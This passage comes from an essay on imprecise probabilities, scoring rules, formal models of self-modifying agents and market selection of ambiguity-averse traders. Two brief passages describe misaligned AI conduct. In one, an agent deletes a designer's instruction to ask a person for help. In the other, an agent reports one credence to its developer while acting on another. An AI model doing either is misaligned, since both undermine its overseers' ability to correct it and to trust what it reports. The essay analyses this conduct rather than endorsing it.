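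The result no longer holds if the two scores are added together, because an agent whose range is 0 to 1 would then receive a penalty of 2 for reporting that range and only 1.5 for reporting 0.5. The method also works for agents that apply E-admissibility and then use the worst-case rule to choose among the permitted options.

The philosopher Jason Konek gives up the demand that one scoring rule should suit every belief state. Instead, he tries to construct, for any coherent imprecise state, a rule under which no other state scores better. His rules use the Hurwicz criterion, which ranks an option by a weighted average of its best and worst expected values. The difficulty is that a rule chosen to favour a range cannot give independent support for having one. For example, the penalty of 0.4 times the width favours the range from 0.4 to 0.6 over a credence of 0.5 only because someone set the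 penalty at that level.

Another option is to deny that a set of probabilities describes a definite state of mind. Schoenfield mentions the possibility that it is indeterminate which attitude a person has, and notes that nobody has clearly explained what psychological fact a set of probability functions represents. This is less of a problem for software, which can store several forecasting models and consult each one.

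### Eliciting a range with a random draw

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, obtain a strictly proper score for credal sets by adding a decision-maker who uses the forecast. They prove that without the decision-maker, if a rule makes honesty at least as good as lying for every member of every credal set, it must give all forecasts the same score. To see why, compare an agent whose range is 0.3 to 0.7 with a precise agent whose credence is 0.5. At credence 0.5, each agent's report must have an expected score at least as good as the other's, so the two expected scores must be equal. The same argument applies to a precise agent with any other credence in the range.

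The decision-maker first tells the forecaster how it will combine the expected utilities from the members of the reported set, for example by averaging them. It then acts on the report and pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of the resulting utility. Honest reporting is optimal under this scheme, but it isn't the only optimal strategy. If the rule is averaging, the forecaster can report only the average and earn the same.

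Singh and colleagues therefore have the decision-maker announce only a probability distribution over ways of weighting the members, and draw one weighting from it after receiving the report. If every weighting has some chance of being drawn, and the decision-maker has a unique best action for every probability function, then only an honest report is optimal.

Suppose the purchasing agent's range is 0.3 to 0.7, and the decision-maker will draw a random point between the reported ends and apply the Brier score to it. If the agent reports only 0.5, the decision-maker always uses 0.5. When the draw would have picked 0.7, this adds (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04 to the agent's expected penalty. Averaged over all draws, the lie adds about 0.013.

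This calculation assumes that the agent judges each payment by the randomly drawn weighting, and so lets the decision-maker settle what the agent's range leaves open. An agent that applied the worst-case rule to the whole arrangement would calculate differently. The method therefore gets around the impossibility theorem only by adding communication, a random draw and a forecaster willing to use someone else's weights. It does not show that the range is more accurate than a single number.

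### Good scores and honest uncertainty

Fröhlich and Williamson judge forecasts by the actions they lead to (*Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, 2024). They assume that the data themselves come from a set of probabilities, as when each toss in a series uses a coin with a different bias. The user of the forecast follows the worst-case rule, and the forecaster tries to minimize the user's worst expected loss.

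No forecast does better than the true set under this score when the forecast must be the same for every case. But for a single known loss function, a precise forecast is often just as good. The optimal precise forecast comes from whichever probability function, among the true set and its mixtures, makes the user's problem hardest, provided that exactly one action is always best under that function. If the forecaster does not know the loss function, a range can be necessary. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that, for any forecast that differs from the true set, the true set does better under some loss function. With its range, for example, the purchasing agent prefers the old supplier to both the new one and the standby contract, which it would not do with any precise forecast.

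When developers train a forecasting model that can output only one probability for each outcome, a strictly proper score can select only among precise outputs. Fröhlich and Williamson show that allowing ranges of probabilities would often change little. Under their uniqueness condition, training for the worst case on one fixed loss function can reach the best possible score with precise outputs alone. Such training doesn't reward a range, and any extra resources needed to produce one would count against it. A range becomes useful when one model has to serve users with different loss functions.

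Calibration, meaning whether a forecast's stated uncertainty is appropriate, can favour a different forecast than scoring does. Fröhlich and Williamson compare calibration to fair insurance, where the premium matches the losses the insurer should expect. Good scores and good calibration agree for precise forecasts, but Fröhlich and Williamson prove that the imprecise forecast with the best score can understate the losses to expect, because it is tuned to one probability function in the set and the data may follow another. A developer who selected models only by their scores could therefore end up with one that recommends good actions but is overconfident about the results.

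Calibration cannot replace accuracy either. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls a series of ranges calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. If the purchasing agent gives each of ten deliveries a 0.3 to 0.7 probability of arriving on time, it is calibrated if three to seven do. But a forecaster who always gives a range of 0 to 1 is calibrated whatever happens, so a developer who selected only for calibration would have no reason to prefer an informative model.

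### From a tie to a switch

If a precise credence is only as accurate as the agent's range, accuracy gives the agent no reason to switch. It would keep the range if rewriting its code used even a few resources. In this respect, a tie in accuracy puts less pressure on the agent to change than having to pay to avoid free information does, because those payments use up resources.

Switching from a range to a precise credence can also make the agent less cautious without changing its accuracy. If the score uses the range's midpoint, the purchasing agent has a Brier penalty of 0.25 with either its range or a credence of 0.5. But with the credence of 0.5, it would place the order that its worst-case rule now rejects.

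To predict that an agent will switch to a precise credence, one would have to show that the precise credence is strictly more accurate on a measure the agent cares about, and that the agent values the added accuracy more than any caution it loses. Berger and Das's result shows the first, if the agent accepts their way of measuring accuracy. These proofs don't show the second, because they compare beliefs with the truth and leave out how the agent acts on those beliefs.

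Outside pressure could also push agents toward precise credences, if developers keep the systems with the best accuracy scores or markets penalize traders with inaccurate beliefs. But a developer can score only what a system reports. An agent that could distinguish reporting a credence from acting on one might report 0.5 to the developer and still use the range from 0.3 to 0.7 to choose a supplier. Selection would make the agent itself precise only if it affected the credences the agent acts on.

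## Formal models of agents that choose their successors

An agent with a credal set could avoid the disadvantages of imprecision by becoming precise, committing to a plan, or adopting a default for choices that its decision rule doesn't settle. Omohundro's prediction depends on which of these changes a self-improving agent would make. Several researchers have built mathematical models of agents that choose their own successors, mainly to find out whether such agents would keep their goals. The agents in these models are precise from the start, but parts of the reasoning also apply to imprecise agents.

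### Three ways to value the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that, at each step, acts and then receives an observation from its environment. Its policy gives an action for every possible history of actions and observations, and each step yields a utility between 0 and 1. The agent discounts the future by multiplying any utility t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. Its total discounted utility is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

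Everitt and colleagues represent self-modification by giving each action two parts. One affects the world, and the other picks the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. The agent can make almost any such change at any time. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because a single policy can already respond to everything the agent has observed.

Their example is a chess program that gets utility for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every position the maximum utility of 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it values the future:

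- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then. It makes the change, because it will then be fully satisfied whether it wins or loses.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on making the choices. It sees no difference between making the change and leaving itself alone, so it may make the change by accident. It may damage its own circuits in the same way.
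- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts that the modified agent will make the later choices. An agent that is satisfied with any position will win fewer games, so the realistic agent rejects the change.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will perform as well as the original would have, measured by the original utility function. The result covers only situations the agent actually reaches. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, as long as its behaviour stays equally good.

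The proof supports Omohundro's claim that agents protect their goals, if they foresee a modification's effects and judge them by their present goals. It can't show that agents become expected-utility maximizers, because every agent in the model already is one.

### Goals, beliefs and decision rules

The agent in this model has one probability function, which self-modification does not change. But it can adopt a policy of acting as if it had other credences, and it would judge that policy by its present ones. Suppose a precise purchasing agent has credence 0.5 that a new supplier will deliver on time, and it considers a successor with credence 0.35. The successor would stay with the old supplier and get 40, whereas the agent expects 50 from the new one. So unless it gets new evidence, the agent has a reason to keep its credence, just as it has a reason to keep its goal.

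The same reasoning gives an imprecise agent some reason to keep its credal set. The agent judges each possible successor by all the probability functions in the set, so a successor that ignored some of them might do badly by the agent's present standard. But this doesn't give the agent a reason to keep the rule it uses to make later choices.

Everitt and colleagues' proof relies on the fact that an expected-utility maximizer values a plan at the weighted average of its value after each possible observation. If a successor would choose worse after one observation and no better after the others, the whole plan is worth less, so the agent rejects that successor.

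By contrast, an agent that follows the worst-case rule plans to take the bet on two coin tosses but would rather decline once it has seen the first toss. It would therefore like a successor that bets whichever way the first toss lands, even though the agent itself would by then consider betting the worse choice. Such an agent could want its successor to have the same goal and credal set but to choose differently.

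Everitt and colleagues also list useful behaviours that a realistic agent might remove from itself. Designers may want an agent to try unfamiliar actions so that it doesn't keep false beliefs about the world. If those experiments lower its expected utility, the agent may modify itself to stop experimenting. Similarly, an agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want may prefer to stop learning.

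Caution could disappear for the same reason, though Everitt and colleagues don't discuss it. Suppose designers instruct a precise agent to ask a person for help whenever its forecasting models disagree. If the agent expects asking to lower its utility overall, it has a reason to delete the instruction. An agent that ranks whole plans by their worst case has no such reason if asking for help improves the worst case. Caution is therefore more likely to survive if it is part of how the agent evaluates its successors.

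### Trusting a successor without checking every choice

The realistic agent can work out what each modification will make it do, but an agent that builds a more capable successor usually can't predict all of the successor's choices, since it would hardly need the successor if it could. It therefore needs general grounds for trusting the successor.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, examined this problem for agents that act only on what they can prove. An agent might build a successor that reasons the same way, which builds another, and so on. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, describes such an agent as "tiling itself", by analogy with identical tiles covering a floor.

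Suppose the agent wants a successor that takes an action only after proving the action safe. To approve the successor without checking each action, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the agent must use those axioms to prove that everything provable from them is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents this in any system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system proves "if S is provable in this system, then S is true", then it also proves S. A system that proved this for every S would therefore prove every statement, including false ones like 0 = 1.

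The agent can sometimes justify building a successor with weaker axioms, but each generation would then have to be weaker than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Because of it, even an agent that is content with its own design may be unable to justify copying it.

Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid this obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he didn't prove that probabilistic agents would keep their design. A 2018 post, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, proposed conditions under which an expected-utility maximizer would keep its design. It called the probabilistic setting "far less explored" and invited readers to look for serious mistakes in the proof.

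### Agents that choose a whole plan

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They ask when an agent trusts its later self and offer what they call mathematical sketches of an answer.

The first result concerns updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In one version of the theory, an agent picks the complete plan with the highest expected utility under its prior, the probability function it had before any observations. It then follows that plan whatever it observes, much as a resolute agent does.

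Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that a plan's expected utility depends only on how the agent ends up behaving. This rules out rewards and penalties for how the agent thinks. For every plan that involves self-modification, another plan then produces the same behaviour without it. The two plans have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

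They state this only for agents with one probability function, but the proof extends easily to credal sets. If the world is fair according to every function in the set, the two plans have the same expected utility under each function. Their worst-case expected utilities are therefore equal, so an agent that chooses its whole plan by the worst-case rule has no reason to prefer the plan with self-modification. Likewise, if E-admissibility permits the plan with self-modification, it also permits the other. Such an agent could remain imprecise indefinitely, even with full access to its own code.

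This is a weak kind of trust, because the agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation and never has to rely on a later decision. Demski and colleagues find their result unsatisfying for that reason and consider it infeasible to build powerful agents this way.

They therefore study another version of the theory, in which the agent decides separately what to do after each observation. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, someone offers it a green button and a red button, erases its memory of the choice, and offers them again. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes its other self will probably choose red, it chooses red too.

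Demski and colleagues prove, under stronger assumptions, that this agent also has no reason to modify itself. The agent must expect no coordination failures, and each modification may change only one later choice. The agent must also know how good its best later choice will be without knowing which choice that is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. An imprecise agent would have to know the value of that choice under every function in its credal set, which is an even stronger assumption.

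### How small errors can produce bad successors

These proofs assume that the agent always finds the best option. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps Everitt and colleagues' model but drops this assumption, letting the agent choose options whose expected utility is up to a small amount ε below that of the best one.

Discounting makes this more dangerous than it sounds. Let γ be 0.9 and ε be 0.01, so that the agent may give up 0.01 out of a possible 10. A loss of 1 that lies 44 steps ahead counts for slightly less than 0.01 today, so the agent may accept a successor that will cause it. Even the loss of everything, if it lies 66 steps ahead, counts for less than 0.01. Tětek and colleagues prove that the expected loss, measured at step t, can be as large as about

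min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The loss grows exponentially until the agent has lost all the utility it could. If the agent can't modify itself, it loses at most ε utility at each step.

Errors in the agent's knowledge do not grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues consider agents that optimize perfectly but have slightly wrong probabilities, utilities or discount factors. With a discount factor of 0.9 and probabilities that are off by at most 0.01 at each step, an agent loses at most about 1.65, however long it runs and whether or not it can modify itself. The agent never adopts a successor that it expects to do worse, and the beliefs behind that expectation are nearly correct.

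The exponential loss is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every imperfect agent to suffer it. They also assume that nobody can correct the agent. The loss matters if people care about the distant future and the agent discounts it only to keep its calculations manageable, but people who discounted the future as steeply as the agent does would hardly mind the loss.

Omohundro expected self-modification to make agents more coherent. Tětek and colleagues' result shows that an agent that optimizes imperfectly could also make itself less coherent, because it may overlook damage far enough in the future. Such an error might make an imprecise agent precise or a precise agent imprecise. Having a credal set is not such an error, since an agent with one could still choose its successor perfectly by its own rule.

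### A successor for the two-toss bet

None of these models includes an agent that has a credal set and picks its successor, but the $0.40 bet on two tosses with an unknown connection provides a simple case. An agent that follows the worst-case rule would pay not to see the first toss, because it would decline the bet after seeing it. Suppose the agent will see the toss anyway, but can choose a successor beforehand. The table gives the expected value of four candidates, depending on how the tosses are related.

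| Successor | When it bets | Tosses always match | Tosses are independent | Tosses always differ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Never | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Resolute and imprecise | After either result | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Precise, treats the tosses as independent | After either result | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Precise, gives a match probability 0.9 | After heads only | $0.30 | $0.05 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

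The last successor assigns a probability of 0.9 to heads on the second toss if the first toss was heads, and 0.1 if it was tails. It therefore bets only after heads.

The agent has a reason to change by its own ranking, and it would pay up to $0.10 to do so. But it is indifferent between the resolute successor and the precise successor that treats the tosses as independent, because they behave the same way. It would rather stay as it is than become the precise agent that expects a match.

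A precise successor bets after heads if it gives a match a probability above 0.4, and after tails if it gives a match a probability below 0.6. So it does as well as the resolute successor if that probability is between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range, it bets after only one result and is worth −$0.20 at worst. Precision helps the agent only if it picks a suitable probability, and to know which probabilities are suitable, it must first work out that it wants to bet after either result. Once it knows that, it could commit to betting without a precise probability.

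### When the agent follows E-admissibility

One function in the agent's credal set gives a match a probability of 0.9. Under that function, betting only after heads is worth $0.25, while betting after either result is worth $0.10. An agent that follows E-admissibility may therefore choose the precise successor that expects a match, even though that successor ranks last under the worst-case rule.

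More generally, if only the successor's behaviour matters, a precise successor that adopts one function from the agent's set will make the best available choices by that function. The agent is therefore usually permitted to become precise.

The agent is not required to choose the precise successor, because a resolute successor could keep the whole credal set and commit to the same plan. The two would behave identically in this problem, so any function that ranks the precise successor best ranks the resolute one equally high. E-admissibility rules out a successor that leaves its later choice to chance. A successor that tossed a separate coin to decide whether to bet would be worth $0.05 under every function, compared with $0.10 for one that always bets. The agent therefore has a reason to settle its later choice in advance, but it can do so without making its beliefs precise.

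### Committing to a plan and adopting a prior

A plan determines what the agent will do in the situations it covers, without changing the agent's beliefs. A single prior guides the agent's choices in every situation, including those that no plan covers. In a fully specified problem, some single prior can often lead to the same choices as a worst-case plan, although which prior does so depends on the payoffs.

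The two successors behave differently when offered a bet that the resolute successor's plan does not cover. Suppose that before either toss, someone offers a bet that costs $0.45 and pays $1 if the tosses match. The precise successor that treats the tosses as independent accepts, because it expects to gain $0.05. The resolute successor has no plan for this bet, so it applies the worst-case rule. It declines because the bet has an expected value of −$0.45 if the tosses always differ. Both successors would look precise to someone who had seen them make only the original bet.

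Precise agents can also have a reason to commit themselves. Demski and colleagues describe counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, the plan to pay is worth half of $100 minus half of $10, or $45. But a precise agent that updates in the usual way refuses to pay once it sees heads, because it then has nothing to gain by paying. If it could choose a successor before the toss, it would want one that pays.

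This agent already has a single probability function, but it still prefers a successor that keeps to a plan. An agent that can choose its successor therefore has reason to favour commitment in cases where precision does not help.

### What could break the tie

The resolute successor and the suitable precise one are tied only if the two-toss bet is all that matters. Other considerations could favour either. The papers on self-modification raise some of these but don't apply them to a choice between a resolute imprecise agent and a precise one, so the conclusions about that choice are inferences.

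Everitt and colleagues note that an agent may benefit from a modification that saves computation and leaves its behaviour essentially the same. A precise successor stores and updates one probability function, while an imprecise one may have to run several models. If the extra models cost even $0.01 per bet, the resolute imprecise successor is worth $0.09 and the agent prefers the precise one. This is probably the best argument for convergence to precision, since it doesn't require a rival or an exploiter.

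But the reduction in computation may be small, or the agent may be able to get it another way, such as by storing its models and consulting them only when something unexpected happens. Finding a suitable prior also takes computation. However, Demski and colleagues' doubts about computing a whole plan at once also apply to the resolute successor if it has to prepare for every contingency. It would need a short rule, such as a default for undecided cases.

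The resolute successor must also follow its plan reliably. Ye argues that resolute agents should welcome free information, but assumes that they are certain to follow their plans. In the two-toss bet, a successor that follows the plan nine times in ten and otherwise declines is worth $0.09, so a small risk of abandoning the plan does little harm. Still, that risk is enough to break an exact tie in favour of a precise successor that needs no commitment. An agent that can rewrite its own code may be able to firmly commit its successor to a plan, but the successor can rewrite code too. It will keep the commitment only if it keeps judging changes by the plan it inherited or can't undo what its predecessor did.

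Problems that the agent did not foresee could favour either successor. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent inside the world has to rely on models that fit inside it, so the agent can't represent everything in full detail, and some problems will fall outside any plan. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone will offer the bet on matching tosses. The precise successor would take it, which lowers its worst-case value from $0.10 to $0.055. The resolute successor would decline and keep its worst-case value of $0.10. An agent that follows the worst-case rule would then choose to stay imprecise. But if unforeseen offers tend to come in pairs like Elga's, the precise successor has the advantage.

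The agent may have to decide without knowing which kind of problem is more common. Demski and colleagues suspect that an agent can never fully learn how good a permanent modification is, because at any time it will have seen only some of the consequences. That is a reason to prefer changes that the successor can reverse. A precise successor that had deleted the other probability functions might be unable to recover them, while an imprecise one could still become precise later.

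Other agents may also treat the two successors differently. Demski and colleagues extend their definition of trust to agents that are not versions of one another, and suggest that work on this could help explain how powerful AI systems might coordinate. A trading partner might find a precise agent easier to predict, since it would need to know only one probability function and one utility function. But those functions could be enormously complicated, and a commitment such as "bet whatever the first toss shows" is easier to check than either of them. Predictability can also be a disadvantage, because it helps exploiters as much as partners. This consideration therefore gives little support to either side, unless a partner insists on dealing with one kind of agent.

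Finally, the agent may have a good reason for its credal set. If it has no evidence about how the tosses are related, it has no evidence that they are independent. Treating them as independent would lead it to act correctly in this bet, but its evidence would not support that belief. An agent that cares only about its winnings would not object to this, though it might if it had to play many times.

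Suppose the tosses always match. An agent that learned this would bet only after heads and expect $0.30 per game. A precise successor that is certain the tosses are independent will never learn this and will keep expecting $0.10. A precise successor that starts with a probability of 0.5 for a match, but is open to other possibilities, makes the same first bet and can learn from the results. Likewise, a long run of matches will barely narrow a credal set that includes functions certain of each possible relation between the tosses. If every function in the set is open to learning, the range can shrink towards the truth.

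An agent that expects to learn therefore has a reason to choose a successor that can learn, whether precise or imprecise. If that successor is imprecise, good enough evidence about a subject may shrink its credal set until it behaves almost like a precise agent on that subject. It could still have a wide range of probabilities on other subjects.

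## Market models of whether ambiguity-averse traders survive

An agent that never examines its own design can still disappear if its rivals gain all the wealth. Omohundro considered competition a weaker force than self-inspection, but economists have studied it since the 1950s. Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman argued then that firms don't need to calculate how to maximize profit, since those that happen to act as if they did will grow and the others will run out of money. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) applies the same idea to investors. Its market selection hypothesis is that wealth moves towards rational decision-makers. If this holds for AI agents that trade, credal sets could become rare without any agent choosing to give one up.

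### How wealth follows accuracy

Suppose that either A or B happens each period, and that A always has a true probability of 0.5. Traders can buy a claim that pays 1 if A happens and another that pays 1 if B happens. Economists call markets complete when traders can bet on every outcome. All traders have logarithmic utility and save the same fraction of their wealth. Each then spends a share of its savings equal to its credence in A on the claim that pays if A happens.

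If trader i has credence pᵢ in A and trader j has credence pⱼ, the ratio of i's wealth to j's changes by a factor of pᵢ/pⱼ when A happens and (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − pⱼ) when B happens. Suppose the true probability of A is 0.5, and one trader knows this while another follows the worst-case rule with a range of 0.6 to 0.8. As long as claims on A cost less than 0.6, the second trader buys more of A than of B. Its worst case is then the lowest probability of A, so it acts as if that probability were 0.6. Its wealth relative to the informed trader's is multiplied by 1.2 after A and by 0.8 after B. One of each reduces this relative wealth to 0.96 of its starting value, so if A and B happen equally often, it halves in about 34 periods.

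The average rate of loss is the relative entropy of the true probabilities with respect to the trader's own:

D = Σ ρ(s) × ln(ρ(s)/p(s)),

where ρ(s) is the true probability of state s and p(s) is the probability the trader acts on. D is zero if the two match and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and it equals the extra penalty the trader would expect under a logarithmic scoring rule.

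| Trader | Probability of A it acts on | Loss per period (nats) | Periods for relative wealth to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true probability | 0.5 | 0 | Never |
| Worst-case rule, range 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.020 | 34 |
| Precise, credence 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.020 | 34 |
| Precise, credence 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.087 | 8 |

If the worst-case trader replaced its range with the midpoint, it would have the same credence as the last trader and would lose wealth four times as fast as it does now. A precise credence helps a trader in this market only if it is closer to the truth than the probability the trader was already acting on.

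In this market, the price of a claim on A is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' credences. Blume and Easley show that wealth shares change exactly as a Bayesian's probabilities for competing models would. If only two traders remain, with credences of 0.4 and 0.6, both survive because they are equally far from the true probability of 0.5. Wealth moves back and forth between them, and the price repeatedly comes close to 0.4 and to 0.6. A trader who held both models and acted on their average would have the correct credence and would take the wealth of both.

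### The theorems and their conditions

Blume and Easley (1992) showed that if all traders save by the same rule, those who maximize expected log wealth eventually own everything. But if no trader maximizes expected log wealth, the most accurate traders may not be the ones who prosper. Sandroni (2000) takes up this difficulty in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*

For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bookmaker always offers even odds. A mechanical rule that stakes 60% of its savings on heads and 40% on tails maximizes expected log wealth. An expected-utility maximizer who knows the coin's bias but is more averse to risk might stake only 55% on heads and 45% on tails. If both save the same fraction of their wealth, the trader's log wealth falls behind the rule's by an average of about 0.005 nats a period, even though the trader is rational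 and has correct beliefs.

Sandroni lets traders choose how much to save. His result, as described in Beker's 2016 lectures, *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*, assumes complete markets, total resources that stay within fixed limits, and equally patient traders who all maximize expected utility. If at least one trader eventually predicts accurately, every trader who does so survives and all the others lose their wealth, so attitudes to risk no longer affect who survives. In 2006, Blume and Easley extended this result to any efficient allocation, meaning one where nobody can gain without someone else losing.

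Patience, measured by the discount factor β, still does. When each period is independent of the last, a trader disappears if its value of

ln β − D

is below the highest in the market. With a discount factor of 0.97, a trader who acts on 0.6 outlasts one who knows the true probability but has a discount factor of 0.95. The extra patience is worth 0.021 nats a period, slightly more than the 0.020 that the error costs.

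Even traders who learn the truth can see their share of wealth shrink toward zero. Blume and Easley compare Bayesians who all have the true model among their hypotheses but have to estimate different numbers of parameters. Extra parameters slow learning. A trader with one more parameter to estimate than another sees its wealth relative to the other's fall roughly in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of periods, which is a factor of ten between period 100 and period 10,000. An agent that keeps more possibilities open can therefore lose ground to other traders even if its beliefs are precise.

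These theorems compare expected-utility maximizers only with each other, so they show which precise beliefs survive but not how an agent with a credal set would do.

### Markets where some bets are missing

If markets are incomplete, a trader with correct beliefs may have no way to bet against one who is wrong. In an example by Blume and Easley, two traders can save only by buying a single asset, which doubles their money each period. One trader expects this, but the other expects the asset to triple their money and therefore saves more. They start with equal wealth, but by the tenth period the accurate trader has about 2.5% of the total. If the traders could also bet on the asset's return, the optimist would lose those bets and eventually disappear from the market.

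If total resources grow without limit or shrink towards zero, the shape of a trader's utility function affects survival even in complete markets. Borovička (2013), in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, shows that when traders' utility doesn't simply add up over time, a trader with less accurate beliefs can survive alongside a more accurate one or even dominate the market.

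### Worst-case traders and aggregate risk

Condie's *Living with ambiguity* (2008) models a complete market where traders who follow the worst-case rule trade alongside an expected-utility maximizer with correct beliefs. Whether the worst-case traders survive depends on aggregate risk, which is uncertainty about the total amount of resources rather than who gets them.

Without aggregate risk, a worst-case trader can survive if the true probability lies in the interior of its set of probabilities. Suppose the true probability of A is 0.7 and the range is again 0.6 to 0.8. The informed trader keeps the price of A at 0.7. At that price, every bet on A or B has an expected loss under some probability in the worst-case trader's range, so it buys equal numbers of both claims and gets the same payoff whatever happens. It loses nothing, but it doesn't affect prices.

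With aggregate risk, somebody has to bear the uncertainty, and whoever does earns a premium. Suppose states A and B each have a true probability of 0.5, the economy produces 3 units in A and 1 in B, and an informed trader with logarithmic utility owns nearly everything. Claims on A cost 0.25 and claims on B cost 0.75, because output is higher in A. The informed trader spends half its savings on each and gets three times as many claims on A as on B.

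A worst-case trader with a range of 0.2 to 0.8 now joins the market and judges portfolios by the logarithm of next period's wealth. The price of A lies inside its range, so it again buys equal numbers of both claims and spends only 25% on A. A precise trader with a credence of 0.25 would invest the same way. This lowers the worst-case trader's growth rate by 0.144 nats a period, so its relative wealth halves in about five periods.

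A trader with a narrower range of 0.4 to 0.6 does better. Since the price is now below the whole range, the trader takes some risk and acts as if the probability of A were 0.4. It loses only 0.020 nats a period. In both cases, the worst-case trader disappears in the long run, as Condie's theorem implies. Blume and Easley conclude that traders of this kind either vanish or survive without affecting prices if the market contains an expected-utility maximizer with correct beliefs.

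That condition is demanding. In the example with aggregate risk, the trader with the narrower range would outlast a precise trader with credence 0.7, who loses 0.087 nats a period. The informed trader also knows the probabilities and the worst-case trader doesn't, so the result may show only that this knowledge is an advantage. Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2014), in *Survival with ambiguity*, therefore study traders who all have the same correct information and differ only in their attitudes to ambiguity.

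### Caution that leads to saving

In their model, each period's outcome comes from one of several probability distributions. Every trader knows how likely each distribution is, but they can bet only on outcomes, since nobody can verify which distribution produced them. An expected-utility maximizer averages the distributions and acts on the result. An ambiguity-averse trader values the future at

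φ⁻¹(Σ μₙ φ(yₙ)),

where μₙ is the probability of distribution n, yₙ is the expected future value under it, and φ is a function that curves downwards. The curve gives bad distributions extra influence. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to expected utility. This trader isn't imprecise, because it has definite probabilities for the distributions. The model therefore tests whether caution survives more directly than it tests whether a credal set does.

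Guerdjikova and Sciubba find two cases in which ambiguity-averse traders survive but have no lasting effect on prices. In the first, the distribution stays the same, so traders learn it and the ambiguity fades. In the second, there is no aggregate risk, and traders can insure themselves fully. If ambiguity persists and a trader can't insure against it, the trader acts like an expected-utility maximizer with wrong beliefs, but may also act as if it were more patient than it is.

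This example compares the two effects. In each period, one of two coins is drawn independently, with equal chances. The first coin lands on A with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, so the true probability of A is 0.5. The trader's plan has an expected future value of 9 with the first coin and 4 with the second, and φ is the logarithm.

- The trader values the plan at √(9 × 4) = 6, whereas an expected-utility maximizer would value it at 6.5.
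- It weights each coin by φ′(y) = 1/y, which puts about 0.69 on the bad coin and 0.31 on the good one. It therefore acts as if the probability of A were about 0.385, at a cost of 0.027 nats.
- Its effective discount factor is its actual one multiplied by Σ μₙ φ′(yₙ) / φ′(6), or about 1.083. The additional saving is worth ln 1.083, or 0.080 nats.

The trader gains about 0.053 nats on an equally patient expected-utility maximizer in that period, although it acts on a worse probability. It saves more as a precaution because the bad coin might govern the future. Guerdjikova and Sciubba explain in a 2012 working paper that this effect is strongest when wealth is close to zero. That keeps the trader's consumption from shrinking toward zero.

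Whether saving outweighs distorted beliefs depends on φ. The trader's ambiguity aversion, −φ″/φ′, measures how sharply φ curves, and its prudence towards ambiguity, −φ‴/φ″, reflects how strongly ambiguity makes it save. Beker gives the published paper's condition, which is that aversion decreases as the trader becomes better off and prudence is at least twice aversion. If there is also aggregate risk, such a trader almost surely survives, and an equally patient expected-utility maximizer with correct beliefs almost surely disappears.

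The logarithm just meets the condition, because its prudence, 2/y, is exactly twice its aversion, 1/y. The square root meets it easily, since its prudence is three times its aversion. If φ(y) = −e^(−αy), prudence and aversion are equal, so the condition fails. The effective discount factor then doesn't change, nothing offsets the distorted beliefs, and the trader disappears if there is aggregate risk. A trader with φ(y) = −1/y is more averse than the logarithmic one and also fails, because its prudence is only one and a half times its aversion. The condition is sufficient for survival, so failing it doesn't prove that this last trader would vanish, but it does suggest that more caution doesn't always make a trader safer.

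This result shows that competition does not always favour expected-utility maximizers, even when they know all the relevant probabilities. But the ambiguity-averse trader wins by saving more. A slightly more patient expected-utility maximizer could do the same, so the result is not evidence that ambiguity aversion improves decisions.

### Pessimists in a market without a saving motive

In Eichberger and Guerdjikova's (2018) *Do Markets Prove Pessimists Right?*, saving cannot explain which traders survive, because all consumers live for two periods, invest everything they receive when young, and consume the proceeds when old. They choose between a safe bond and a risky asset and base their forecasts on past prices and dividends. Bayesians trust the observed frequencies. Optimists and pessimists give weight γ to the possibility that those frequencies are misleading, and assign that weight to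 the best or worst prices and dividends they consider possible, respectively. After each generation, the types that earned more become more common.

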